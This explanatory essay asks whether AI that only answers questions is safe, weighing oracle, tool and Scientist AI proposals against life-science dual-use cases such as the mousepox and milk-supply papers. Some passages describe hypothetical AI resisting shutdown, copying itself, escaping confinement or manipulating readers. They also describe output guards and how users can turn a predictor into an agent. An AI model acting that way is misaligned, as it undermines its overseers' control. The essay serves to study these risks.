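# Whether AI that only answers questions is safe when the answers are hazardous: evidence from dual-use review in the life sciences

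## Background: AI that only answers, and research that can be misused

An answer-only system is an artificial intelligence (AI) that replies to questions but cannot take other actions, such as sending an email, running a program or placing an order. A person decides what to do with its answers. Researchers have for many years proposed such systems, under names such as "oracle AI" and "Scientist AI", as a safer kind of AI, arguing that a machine that cannot act cannot carry out a harmful plan of its own. But a true answer can still help a person do harm, a problem the life sciences faced well before language models existed. For more than twenty years, biologists, journal editors and governments have argued over sound, well-meant research that others could misuse. Their decisions and the outcomes offer a way to judge how much safer an AI is if it only answers questions.

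### How a language model answers

Most AI systems that answer questions today are built on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of writing. The model contains a neural network, which is made of many simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months and gives the model a broad base of information. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't. This teaches the model to respond usefully to questions rather than merely continue text, and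 can also teach it to decline some questions.

When a user types a question, the model builds a reply one fragment at a time instead of retrieving one written in advance. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, given the question and the reply so far, then picks one, usually with some randomness. This randomness is one reason the same question, asked twice, can get two different answers.

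Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these steps a "chain of thought" and credits them with large gains on hard problems in mathematics and science, because the model can break a problem into smaller ones. A system can work through a difficult scientific problem this way without doing anything except produce text, so restricting it to answering questions does not limit how expert its answers can be.

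### How an agent differs

An agent is an AI that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or placing orders. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines agents by a loop in which they act, observe the effect and adjust what they do next. Developers build the loop by wrapping ordinary software around a language model. The software passes the model's output to a tool, such as a web browser, and feeds the result back as text, and the model then produces the next step. If someone wants a cheap flight from Lisbon to Oslo, an answer-only system describes the routes, while an agent opens the airlines' sites, finds that the cheapest seat has gone, chooses another and buys the ticket.

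Where exactly the line falls is a matter of convention. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, required four properties before they would count a product as one:

- it operates with little human oversight;
- it pursues a high-level goal by planning, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own;
- it changes its surroundings, which meant having write access to a computer;
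- it copes with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

A chatbot that searches the web before replying is a borderline case. Staufer and colleagues classed such chatbots separately from browser agents because the chatbots mainly retrieve and summarise information. That seems right for hazardous information, since searching changes what the answer contains but not who acts on it.

Staufer and colleagues write that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what the model wrote, whereas agents can cause harm directly. The practical difference is that with an answer-only system, there is always a person between the output and any damage.

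Few leading products in 2026 are purely chat systems or purely agents. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications, and twelve of the 30 agents in the index are chat applications with tools attached. Nearly all 30 run on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), which people also use for conversation. Use is also shifting towards agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. Inside OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use.

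Plain question answering is still common, though. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports from OpenAI's figures that about one in five consumer messages is a request for information. Practical advice is the largest use, at 28.1% of requests, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). "Answer-only" therefore describes a way of using a model at least as much as a kind of model. A developer can make a system answer-only by giving it no tools, but the same model may power an agent elsewhere.

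### Dual-use research and the three points of control

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause harm. For example, an engineer might test every bicycle lock on the market and publish a table showing which ones fail and why. Manufacturers could use the table to fix their designs and cyclists could use it to buy better locks, but a thief could use it to choose which bicycles to steal. The study is accurate and well-intentioned, and the engineer probably could not cut anything that would hinder the thief without also leaving manufacturers less informed, since both want the same facts.

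Much knowledge about disease can be misused to some degree, and no government could sensibly control all of it. Policy has concentrated on the small part that reviewers judge most dangerous, called "dual-use research of concern". Several groups share the work of controlling it. Investigators design and run the studies, and their institutions, mostly universities, employ them and are accountable for them. Funders, which in the United States are often federal agencies, pay for the research, and journals decide what to publish.

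These parties can intervene when someone applies for funding, while the work is under way, and when the results are about to be published. The current American rules cover all three stages. The United States Government (2026) issued them on 20 July as its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, replacing a 2024 policy on dual-use research. The rules bar federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which roughly means work that makes a biological agent more harmful and could have serious consequences for society.

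Control is tightest at the funding stage. Before applying, an investigator must state in writing whether the project meets the definition or might later meet it. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the agency checks it again. Borderline projects go to a single independent review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days. The same body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that declared no concern. This power matters because the process starts with researchers judging their own projects.

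While a reviewed project is under way, a committee of at least five experts at the institution checks it at least once a year. If an experiment turns out to meet the definition, the investigator must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose its federal grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. The policy encourages institutions that take no federal money to do something equivalent, but does not require it.

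The language on publication is noticeably softer. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. The drafters may have had little choice, since the rules work mainly as conditions on grants. There is also an old argument that publication is the wrong stage to intervene. In *Between Publishing and Perishing?*, an account of a 2012 controversy, Tu points out that scientists collaborate as they work, so colleagues in other laboratories may know the methods and results long before a manuscript reaches an editor. Tu quotes one critic, the Rutgers scientist Richard Ebright, who called publication controls "utterly futile" and wanted the research itself to stop.

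Stopping research also has drawbacks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported in July that the American Society for Microbiology objected to the new policy's broad categories, saying they would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. How the rules will work in practice is not yet known. The government planned to implement them from mid-November 2026, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

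The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a committee of outside experts that advises the US government on dual-use research when asked. It grew out of a recommendation in the National Academies study known as the Fink report, and first met in June 2005. It reports to the health secretary and to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. It can have up to 25 voting members, from fields including microbiology, public health, law enforcement and scientific publishing, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*.

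NSABB only advises. Its opinions have carried weight, but it is a small operation, with yearly running costs of $147,127, excluding staff, according to its charter. Its current status is unclear. NIH lists five voting members and no meeting since November 2024, and the charter filed in April 2024 was to lapse after two years unless renewed. The July 2026 policy assigns the review of proposals to the new independent body and gives NSABB no role.

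### The paper and the model

A scientific paper has no goals or tools, and it does nothing until somebody reads it. Yet in December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) judged two papers on bird flu too dangerous to print in full and advised two leading journals to withhold key methods. The board reversed that advice the following March, but its initial concern raises the question of how much safer an AI becomes when it loses the ability to act and can only answer questions.

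Limiting an AI to answering questions prevents it from causing harm directly, but a reader can still use its answers to cause harm, which is also the only way a research paper can do damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that general-purpose AI systems can already supply information relevant to biological weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. According to the same report, it is unclear how much material obstacles still hinder someone who has the information. This uncertainty applies equally to papers and AI models.

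Biology is a useful comparison because it offers real decisions about hazardous knowledge, with recorded reasons and, in some cases, visible results. The US government has already connected the two subjects by asking NSABB, under the 2024 policy, to study the risks of computational models in biology. According to NIH, the assignment ranged from the publication of computational research to safeguards on AI models already in use, including checks on who the customers are.

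Under the policy that followed in 2026, harm "could include an information hazard", a risk that arises because true information spreads. But the policy does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the biological agent. A chatbot's reply to a member of the public normally goes through none of the three control points, because nobody has applied for a grant, run an experiment or submitted a manuscript.

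Two differences between papers and models limit how far lessons from reviewing papers apply to models. First, a paper's text is fixed, so a reviewer can read all of it before publication and make one decision about it. A model composes a new answer each time, so a reviewer can only try a sample of questions and infer how the model will respond to the rest. Second, a journal cannot call back an article that people have read, while a company that runs a model on its own computers can change the model's answers after release. This is not possible with open weights, where anyone can download the trained model, run it and alter it.

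A paper is also the same for every reader. It is written for trained readers, and a beginner who gets stuck on the methods gets no further help from it. A hazardous answer from a model is more useful than a hazardous paragraph in print because the model fits its answer to the person asking. It can explain a step that the author took for granted and, if the person reports that something went wrong, suggest why.

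It also lets a developer treat some users differently from others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Fable is open to all users and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos. Journals had nothing comparable in 2012. Tu recounts that the editors of *Science* and *Nature* could not see how to get sensitive details only to legitimate scientists.

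## The argument that an AI which cannot act cannot do harm

The case for answer-only systems comes down to a short argument:

1. Catastrophic harm from an AI comes from the AI's own actions.
2. An answer-only system takes no actions in the world.
3. So an answer-only system cannot cause catastrophic harm.

The researchers who proposed AI that only answers questions defended more careful versions of this argument. They mostly worried about a machine more capable than people pursuing goals that nobody meant it to have. Most of their critics have attacked the second premise, arguing that an answer can change the world through whoever reads it. The first premise has drawn less attention, but it is the one that fails when a reader puts a true answer to bad use.

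### Oracle AI and tool AI

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave an early full treatment of oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Such a system might be far more intelligent than its makers and might have flawed goals, so they examined ways to control it, such as isolating it physically or shaping its goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

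The same year, Holden Karnofsky made a different proposal while assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to build a powerful AI with goals that were safe for humanity. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he criticized the institute for assuming that such an AI would be an agent. He gave Google Maps as a counterexample. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings, and the program has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver.

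Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as programs that share a first step, which is to calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool only displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from what follows in nearly all existing software, and so could choose which second step to write. He also distinguished tools from oracles. He understood the oracle proposals to describe an agent confined to a box, whereas a tool would have no desires that needed to be contained.

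Many readers were unconvinced. Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), treated the tool as another kind of oracle that makes plans. A commenter under Karnofsky's post accepted that driving directions are probably harmless, but pointed out that the main benefits of a very capable AI would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them. Another, a systems administrator, said that in ordinary computing, a program that answers a question reliably soon gets permission to act on the answer, because approving every step by hand is a nuisance. Replies collected in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* predicted the same for AI. Many chat applications now come with tools attached, which largely bears out that prediction.

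That is an objection about what people will build, though. It leaves open whether a tool that stays a tool is safe.

### Scientist AI

The most developed version of this argument comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who pioneered the neural networks behind today's AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A person who is fully paralysed but conscious may be brilliant and want many things, yet has no affordances. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control dangerously, so removing any one would remove most of that risk. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, keeps the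 intelligence, removes the goals and limits affordances to a single kind of output.

The design has two components. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, gives an example in which the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05.

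Several features are meant to keep the system from turning into an agent. It computes only in response to a question and has no memory between questions. Every query goes to a fresh copy, and the same query always gets the same result. The lack of memory matters because an agent that pursues a goal over time has to store the goal and keep track of its own situation.

A further restriction is to have the system report probabilities instead of plans. There are many acceptable ways to write a plan or an essay, and a hidden aim could influence which one a system produces. But given fixed data and starting assumptions, a well-posed question has only one correct probability, so a system that reports it cannot choose its answer for its effects. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real neural network would only approximate that probability, and they count controlling the error among the main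 research problems.

LawZero has since turned the proposal into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which sets two requirements for training. First, the data must distinguish "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true". Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, some of which is deceptive or self-interested, and may pick up those habits. Scientist AI would treat such writing as evidence to explain. Second, training must never reward the system for what happens in the world after it releases an answer, a condition the paper calls consequence-invariance.

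Their central result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set level even with a safety check on its answers. Imagine all the predictors that training could start from, grouped by how well they score on the training objective. Some share of each group is dangerous. Let R be the largest such share in any group, and let C be the most that training could multiply it by. Then

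probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

With made-up figures, if R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated false predictions, and that C is small because nothing in the training pushes towards that pattern.

This argument is respectable, but much of it depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested on a full system. The paper lists requirements for sorting the training data but gives no finished algorithm. At least one critic, in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, expects the approach to run into the same alignment failures as agents. Even if the argument succeeds completely, it addresses only the risk that the predictor goes wrong.

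### Three different harms

"Harm" in the original argument covers at least three things, and an answer-only design does not protect equally well against all of them.

One risk is that the system pursues its own goals. It might, for example, copy itself to other computers or resist being switched off. The argument is strongest for this risk, because a system cannot do these things directly without tools and has no reason to try without goals.

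An AI that only answers questions could also do harm by manipulating the reader through its answers. This is a problem for the second premise, because giving an answer is then a way of acting. Bengio and colleagues accept the point, and note that even an oracle can be viewed as an agent that acts through its users. An AI built to maximise its long-run accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable. Some predictions are also self-fulfilling. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match.

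Consequence-invariance is one defence against this, because training gives the predictor no reason to favour one outcome over another. The 2025 proposal also lets users ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which removes the answer's own influence from the calculation. Whether these defences work is a technical question, but it is at least one the designers set out to answer.

The remaining harm is misuse, in which a reader uses a true answer to hurt people. Even if the second premise always holds, and the system has no goals, answers honestly and does not try to influence anyone, the reader can still do terrible damage. The first premise is therefore false, because the harm comes from the reader's action rather than the AI's. A defender could narrow that premise to harm that an AI causes by itself, but the argument would then show only that an answer-only system cannot cause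 a catastrophe by itself. That is worth knowing, but it does not rule out someone using the system's answers to make a biological weapon.

The formal result does not help much here either. It applies to harms that require many coordinated errors, but an attacker can do harm with a correct answer. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other. That is plausible for hidden goals, because a predictor that lied about dangers would be less accurate. For misuse, however, greater accuracy tends to reduce safety, because correct answers to hazardous questions save an attacker time that wrong answers would waste.

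### What the proponents concede

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who were among the people who proposed these systems, warned in 2012 that an oracle's answers "might in themselves be dangerous". A reader in the debate over Karnofsky's post, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection*, argued that even if tool AI were the only kind available, people could use it for purposes as destructive as nuclear weapons. The reader added that much smaller groups could do so, without the easy warning signs.

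Bengio and colleagues write that Scientist AI is meant to prevent accidental loss of control, but that "further measures are needed to prevent misuse". The misuses they list include designing biological weapons and writing propaganda tailored to its targets. They say technical measures alone cannot deal with such risks and that laws and treaties are also needed. The 2026 paper's safety argument excludes deliberate misuse and questions crafted to trick the system.

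They also concede that a user can turn the system into an agent. The user asks what someone should do to achieve a goal, carries out the suggestion, and includes the result in the next question. Repeating this produces the loop of acting and observing that defines an agent. The user supplies the goal, and the user's notes supply the memory that the designers left out. This can happen without any bad intent. A shop that asks every morning how to increase sales, follows the advice, and reports the day's takings the next morning has built a slow agent, perhaps without realizing it. Software could run the same loop thousands of times faster, with no person checking the steps.

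Whether a system is non-agentic depends on both the predictor and how people use it, and a developer can guarantee only that the predictor itself is non-agentic. Similarly, *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI as one protective layer that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

### The library, the librarian and the consultant

People do not treat all sources that only give answers alike. A public library lends chemistry textbooks to anyone with a card, and few people would blame it if a borrower used one to commit a crime. Other facts explain that judgement at least as well as the argument from inaction does. The books are already public, readers have to find and understand the right passage unaided, and the library does not know why they want it. If a library put stolen weapon designs on its shelves, hardly anyone would call that safe, even though the library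 would still only be lending.

A reference librarian finds the right source, explains how to use it and answers follow-up questions, usually without asking for a reason, since readers are entitled to their privacy. But if a reader mentions that the question is about poisoning a relative, most people would expect the librarian to stop helping. The librarian would still only be talking, but would now know what the answer is for.

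A hired consultant works on the client's particular problem, spots mistakes in the client's attempts and comes back the following week. A consultant could knowingly advise a client on building a weapon without ever touching one. Many legal systems treat knowingly helping with a crime as itself a crime, and advice can count as help.

The safety question is whether harm becomes more likely, and a person can make it more likely without deserving any blame. For example, a librarian who unknowingly helps a poisoner find the right book makes the poisoning easier. A defender of the argument might answer that the poisoner is responsible for the poisoning. That may be right about blame, at least where the adviser knew nothing, but it doesn't affect whether the advice made harm more likely.

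In all three cases the ability to act is zero, but the danger varies a good deal. It depends on how hazardous the content is, how closely the answer fits the person's problem, how much follow-up help the person gets, and whether anyone knows enough about the purpose to stop. Today's chatbots are like the consultant in how closely they fit answers to the problem and how much follow-up help they give. They are closer to the library in how little they know about the purpose, because they serve huge numbers of strangers and have little means of checking what those people intend.

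In its simplest form, Scientist AI would be less helpful than a consultant, since it would only assign a probability to a statement the user has already thought of. But its designers also want it to propose hypotheses and experiments, because much of its value to science would come from this work. The more of it the AI does, the more its help would resemble a consultant's.

A case from drug discovery shows how little agency an AI system needs to produce hazardous answers. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes a model that only proposes molecules. The team had built it to help find medicines and reported that it could also propose highly toxic compounds. They made none of these compounds and did not publish the list of new ones. They concluded that researchers in their field, themselves included, had given too little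 thought to misuse. A proposed molecule is far from a weapon, and the team could not confirm the predictions without making the compounds. But the model had no goals, no tools and nobody to manipulate, so any danger it posed came entirely from what a person might do with its output.

### Can the system guard its own answers?

Bengio's group proposes a safeguard against misuse. A system that can predict the consequences of other events can also predict the consequences of releasing an answer. The software around the predictor could check each answer this way and withhold any that are too risky.

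LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether a certain series of steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor first works out its answer, a 55% chance of success, without showing it to the user. It then estimates the chance of an outcome the designers have marked as harmful, both if it releases this figure and if it releases nothing. The estimate for releasing the figure is 30%, which is far too high, so the user gets a symbol meaning "no prediction".

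The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues defines the comparison exactly. Call the designated harm H, and let *c* be the context, meaning what the system has to go on about the situation. The added risk from an answer is

log-odds of H given *c* and the answer − log-odds of H given *c* and no answer,

where a negative result counts as zero. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If the added risk reaches a chosen threshold, the software withholds the answer.

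LawZero's example gives no figure for the second estimate, but if it were 1%, the odds of harm would rise from 1:99 to 3:7, a roughly 42-fold increase. An advantage of comparing odds is that a rise from one in a million to three in a million counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 3%. A rule that subtracted one probability from the other would give almost no weight to the first rise, even if the harm were a pandemic.

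The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to supply, starting with the definition of harm, H. People have to choose H, and Bengio and colleagues call this choice a "very important and difficult normative question" that they do not resolve. The system can consider several readings of a definition and withhold an answer if it would be dangerous under a plausible reading. This helps with vague wording, but much less with a kind of harm the designers never thought of.

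The guard also needs information about who is asking. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may type the same sentence, and if the guard has no other context, it must treat them the same way. It can then only estimate the risk across everyone who might plausibly ask, so it will either turn away the researcher or help the attacker. A consultant would ask for credentials, but a question-answering system cannot verify a typed claim unless someone connects it to outside checks.

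Earlier questions matter too, because a series of answers may together reveal something that no single answer does. The paper therefore sets one threshold for individual answers and another for the total risk over the whole period of use. But the predictor is designed to have no memory between questions, so the surrounding software would have to keep the history and feed it back in, which the paper makes optional. Forgetting each question helps keep the system from becoming an agent, but it also makes it harder to catch a user who is assembling something dangerous.

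To judge what an answer adds compared with silence, the guard needs a good estimate of what the user could find or work out anyway, which even human experts find hard to measure. The rule also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues note that situations where silence is also risky need separate analysis. Such situations are common in medicine, where a doctor treating a poisoned patient may need the same facts as the poisoner.

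Finally, the guard has to recognise the hazard. Its estimates can be only as good as the evidence in its training data, and the paper does not settle whether that evidence would be enough. This is a particular worry in research, where a result may be dangerous in a way that nobody has yet described. The 2025 proposal requires a guard at least as capable as the system it checks, which in biology seems to rule out a guard without dangerous knowledge.

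A guard with all this information could prevent a great deal of misuse. It would do so by taking into account the consequences that the predictor itself is supposed to ignore, so the protection would not come from the system's inability to act. Companies already place similar filters around ordinary chatbots, though LawZero hopes that its estimates would be more honest and harder to manipulate. The guard is also part of the software around the predictor, so it protects only while whoever runs the system keeps it switched on.

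## Information hazards: how a true answer can be dangerous

If people can do harm with true answers, someone has to decide which ones to withhold, and that requires understanding how true information causes harm. The usual starting point is *Information Hazards* (2011) by Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who examined oracle AI. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. Under this definition, a weapon design in a locked drawer is already a hazard if someone might steal it.

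Many information hazards are trivial. Bostrom's father, for example, would avoid the news all day so that he could enjoy the replay of a match in the evening, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had watched it live, would drop enough hints to give away the winner. Bostrom catalogued the harms that information can cause without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, so calling something an information hazard does not imply that anyone should suppress it.

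False information also does harm, such as when a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that two medicines are safe together. The developer should fix this by making the chatbot more accurate, but greater accuracy would not remove an information hazard, because the dangerous answer is already true.

Hazardous information isn't always secret, since much of it is in public libraries, and many secrets, such as a surprise party, are harmless. Secrecy is one possible response to a hazard. Bostrom mentions others, including tolerating the risk, spending less on finding the information, and publishing more of it when the problem is a half-truth. He also warns that rules restricting information have often served special interests.

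Dual use and information hazards overlap only partly. A burglar could exploit a family's holiday dates, though they are not research, and a dual-use item may be a machine or a material rather than information. The overlap is large in biology. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that no clear line separates biological information that could only do harm from information that everyone can safely share.

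### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by how the information passes from one person to another. Four of his six categories matter most for scientific questions.

A data hazard comes from specific details that someone needs to cause harm, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon or, on a smaller scale, the combination to somebody's bicycle lock.

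An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Showing that something is possible can itself be hazardous, because rivals then know that their effort will not be wasted. After August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, whether or not it had seen a design.

An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public. An attacker has to search through many ways to do harm for a good one, so a hint about where to look saves work. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples in which no one needed to reveal a technique. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them. Decades later, American worry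 about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme.

Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy. Bostrom mentions bad role models, and companies whose way of organising work gives them an edge until a competitor imitates it. Copycat crime is another plausible case. In the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association cites research suggesting that media coverage affects how criminals commit crimes more than it makes people want to commit them. For example, a car thief might copy a method from a television drama. According to the passage Detlefsen quotes, nobody knows how strong the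 connection is.

One disclosure can create several of these hazards at once, and a precaution against one may not reduce the others. The drug-discovery team that found its model could propose highly toxic compounds did not publish the list of new ones, but readers still learned that a model could do this.

### The hazard depends on who is reading

Biosecurity developed to control dangerous materials, which a laboratory can list, count and lock away. Lewis and colleagues think that information is increasingly the greater worry and that the existing rules handle it poorly. Part of the difficulty is that the danger of a fact depends on who has it. A finding that is dangerous to give a hostile state may be useless to a lone attacker with no laboratory.

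The danger of publishing an insight that an expert could easily work out therefore depends on who the plausible attackers are. If they are few and highly skilled, they probably have the insight already, so publishing it adds little risk and helps the people working on defences. If they are numerous and unskilled, most of them might never work it out unaided. The argument that any competent biologist could have supplied the information is a fair defence of a paper in a specialist journal, but a much weaker defence of a chatbot open to the public, because most of the people asking are not competent biologists.

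Lewis and colleagues recommend trying to predict hazardous results before the work begins, considering how much a result would help good and bad actors, and releasing it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones. They prefer early decisions because a late attempt at secrecy tends to backfire. A public row over a manuscript draws attention to its contents, and attackers can learn from it which approaches experts fear. Secrecy also keeps a finding from scientists who could check whether it is dangerous or develop a countermeasure. When it is unclear how dangerous a finding is, they lean towards caution, because underestimating a severe hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

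### Mousepox, 2001

The Australian researchers Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw were looking for a way to control mouse populations when they made a version of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result raised the question of whether someone could defeat the smallpox vaccine too.

Two committees had reviewed the proposal beforehand, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. The researchers had mentioned that the virus might be lethal but thought this unlikely. By Jackson's account, neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment. They considered the experiment's risks to people and the environment but apparently did not discuss whether the result might be dangerous to know.

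Once they had the result, Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two leading experts on smallpox, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress it. The head of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, contacted the government, which had no objection because it found no breach of the treaty banning biological weapons. That test was easy to pass, since the treaty permits work with a peaceful purpose whatever a reader might later do with it. The *Journal of Virology*, which had printed similar papers and expected no trouble, published this one in February 2001.

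The argument started in the press. Ramshaw had mentioned the paper and its implications for the smallpox vaccine in a *New Scientist* interview on another subject, and the magazine timed an article to coincide with the paper's publication. Jackson thought the article sensationalised the work. The press covered the story heavily, and coverage increased again after the anthrax letters of October 2001. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a spokesman for Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory, who said it was important for scientists to know the full potential of their discoveries, but that this also brought possibilities "to the attention of the unscrupulous".

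Lewis and colleagues describe the competing views. The Australian government favoured publication mainly because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. Critics replied that information about how someone might manipulate smallpox was only a danger to society. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs. Another group at the same institution said the result was predictable and nobody should have attempted the experiment.

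If specialists could have predicted the result, as that last criticism claims, then a skilled attacker could have too, and the paper revealed less than it seemed to. The remaining danger is mostly an attention hazard, and the magazine article probably contributed more to that than the journal did. But the paper did demonstrate a result that specialists could previously only have predicted.

The paper stayed in print, and the disagreement never fully ended. Lewis and colleagues lean towards the critics. They see the worst case, a deliberate release of vaccine-resistant smallpox, as a threat to civilisation, and think reasons for disclosure such as "raising the alarm" may have to be stronger when so much is at stake.

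### The milk supply, 2005

Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University built a mathematical model of a hypothetical attack on the American milk supply. They used public facts, not a new experiment, to show how much harm such an attack might do and what could prevent it.

According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, Wein had discussed the work the previous autumn with the health department, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the dairy industry. A health official then asked for the paper. Wein sent it, heard nothing back and assumed there was no problem. In late May 2005, shortly before the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was due to publish the paper, an assistant health secretary, Stewart Simonson, asked the journal to withhold it, calling it a "road map for terrorists". He objected to the amount of detail about where the milk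 supply might be vulnerable.

The journal paused publication, and officials met the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts, and colleagues. The journal published the paper at the end of June without any substantive change, according to *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005). In an accompanying editorial, Alberts wrote that the Academy could find nothing in the paper important to a terrorist that was not already available on the web. He added that publication could make the country safer, partly because many of the guidelines on protecting food were voluntary and public pressure would help enforce them. Wein said that neither the industry nor the government had visibly shifted its focus from food safety to security. The health department did not change its position. Its spokesman pointed out that the department "and not the Academy" would have to deal with the consequences if the worst happened.

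Detlefsen, of the dairy industry, complained in the National Academies volume that such debates always seem to end with the claim that terrorists already know everything in the article. That claim overlooks people who are not terrorists in the usual sense, such as a disturbed or misguided citizen who had never thought of the idea until it was in the news. The story ran in more than 500 newspapers. Detlefsen agreed that the scenario was not new, since regulators had raised it with the industry in 2002, but he pointed out that they had been dealing with it quietly.

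Alberts and Detlefsen were therefore addressing different concerns. Alberts was defending the release of the data, and may have been right that every fact was already public. But that hardly matters to Detlefsen's concern, which was that the paper would draw attention to those facts. Alberts's case for publishing also depended on attention, because the paper could put pressure on the industry only if people noticed it. He could consistently argue that the public needed alerting more than attackers did, but that is a judgement about who was likely to read the paper, which a web search cannot settle.

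Milton Leitenberg, a biosecurity scholar at the University of Maryland, also disputed several of the paper's key assumptions and thought it exaggerated the threat. Any part that was wrong was not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, though even a mistaken paper can give an attacker an idea. Detlefsen conceded that the government-era research he thought contradicted Wein was not public. Secrecy had protected the defences but had also kept an outside analyst from learning how good they were.

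### Which hazards an answer can carry

An answer-only system can create every one of these hazards. Bostrom calls the general case an "information infrastructure misuse hazard", in which a system works exactly as its makers specified and still serves someone's harmful purpose. His typology lists this separately from the danger that answer-only designs are mainly meant to address, that a very capable AI talks or hacks its way out of confinement.

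Retrieving data is the most familiar case and the easiest to police, because a developer can at least list the details that the system should not give out. Ideas are harder to police, because a user who describes a goal and asks for approaches may get one that the developer did not anticipate. One sentence may be enough for a user with the skill to work out the rest.

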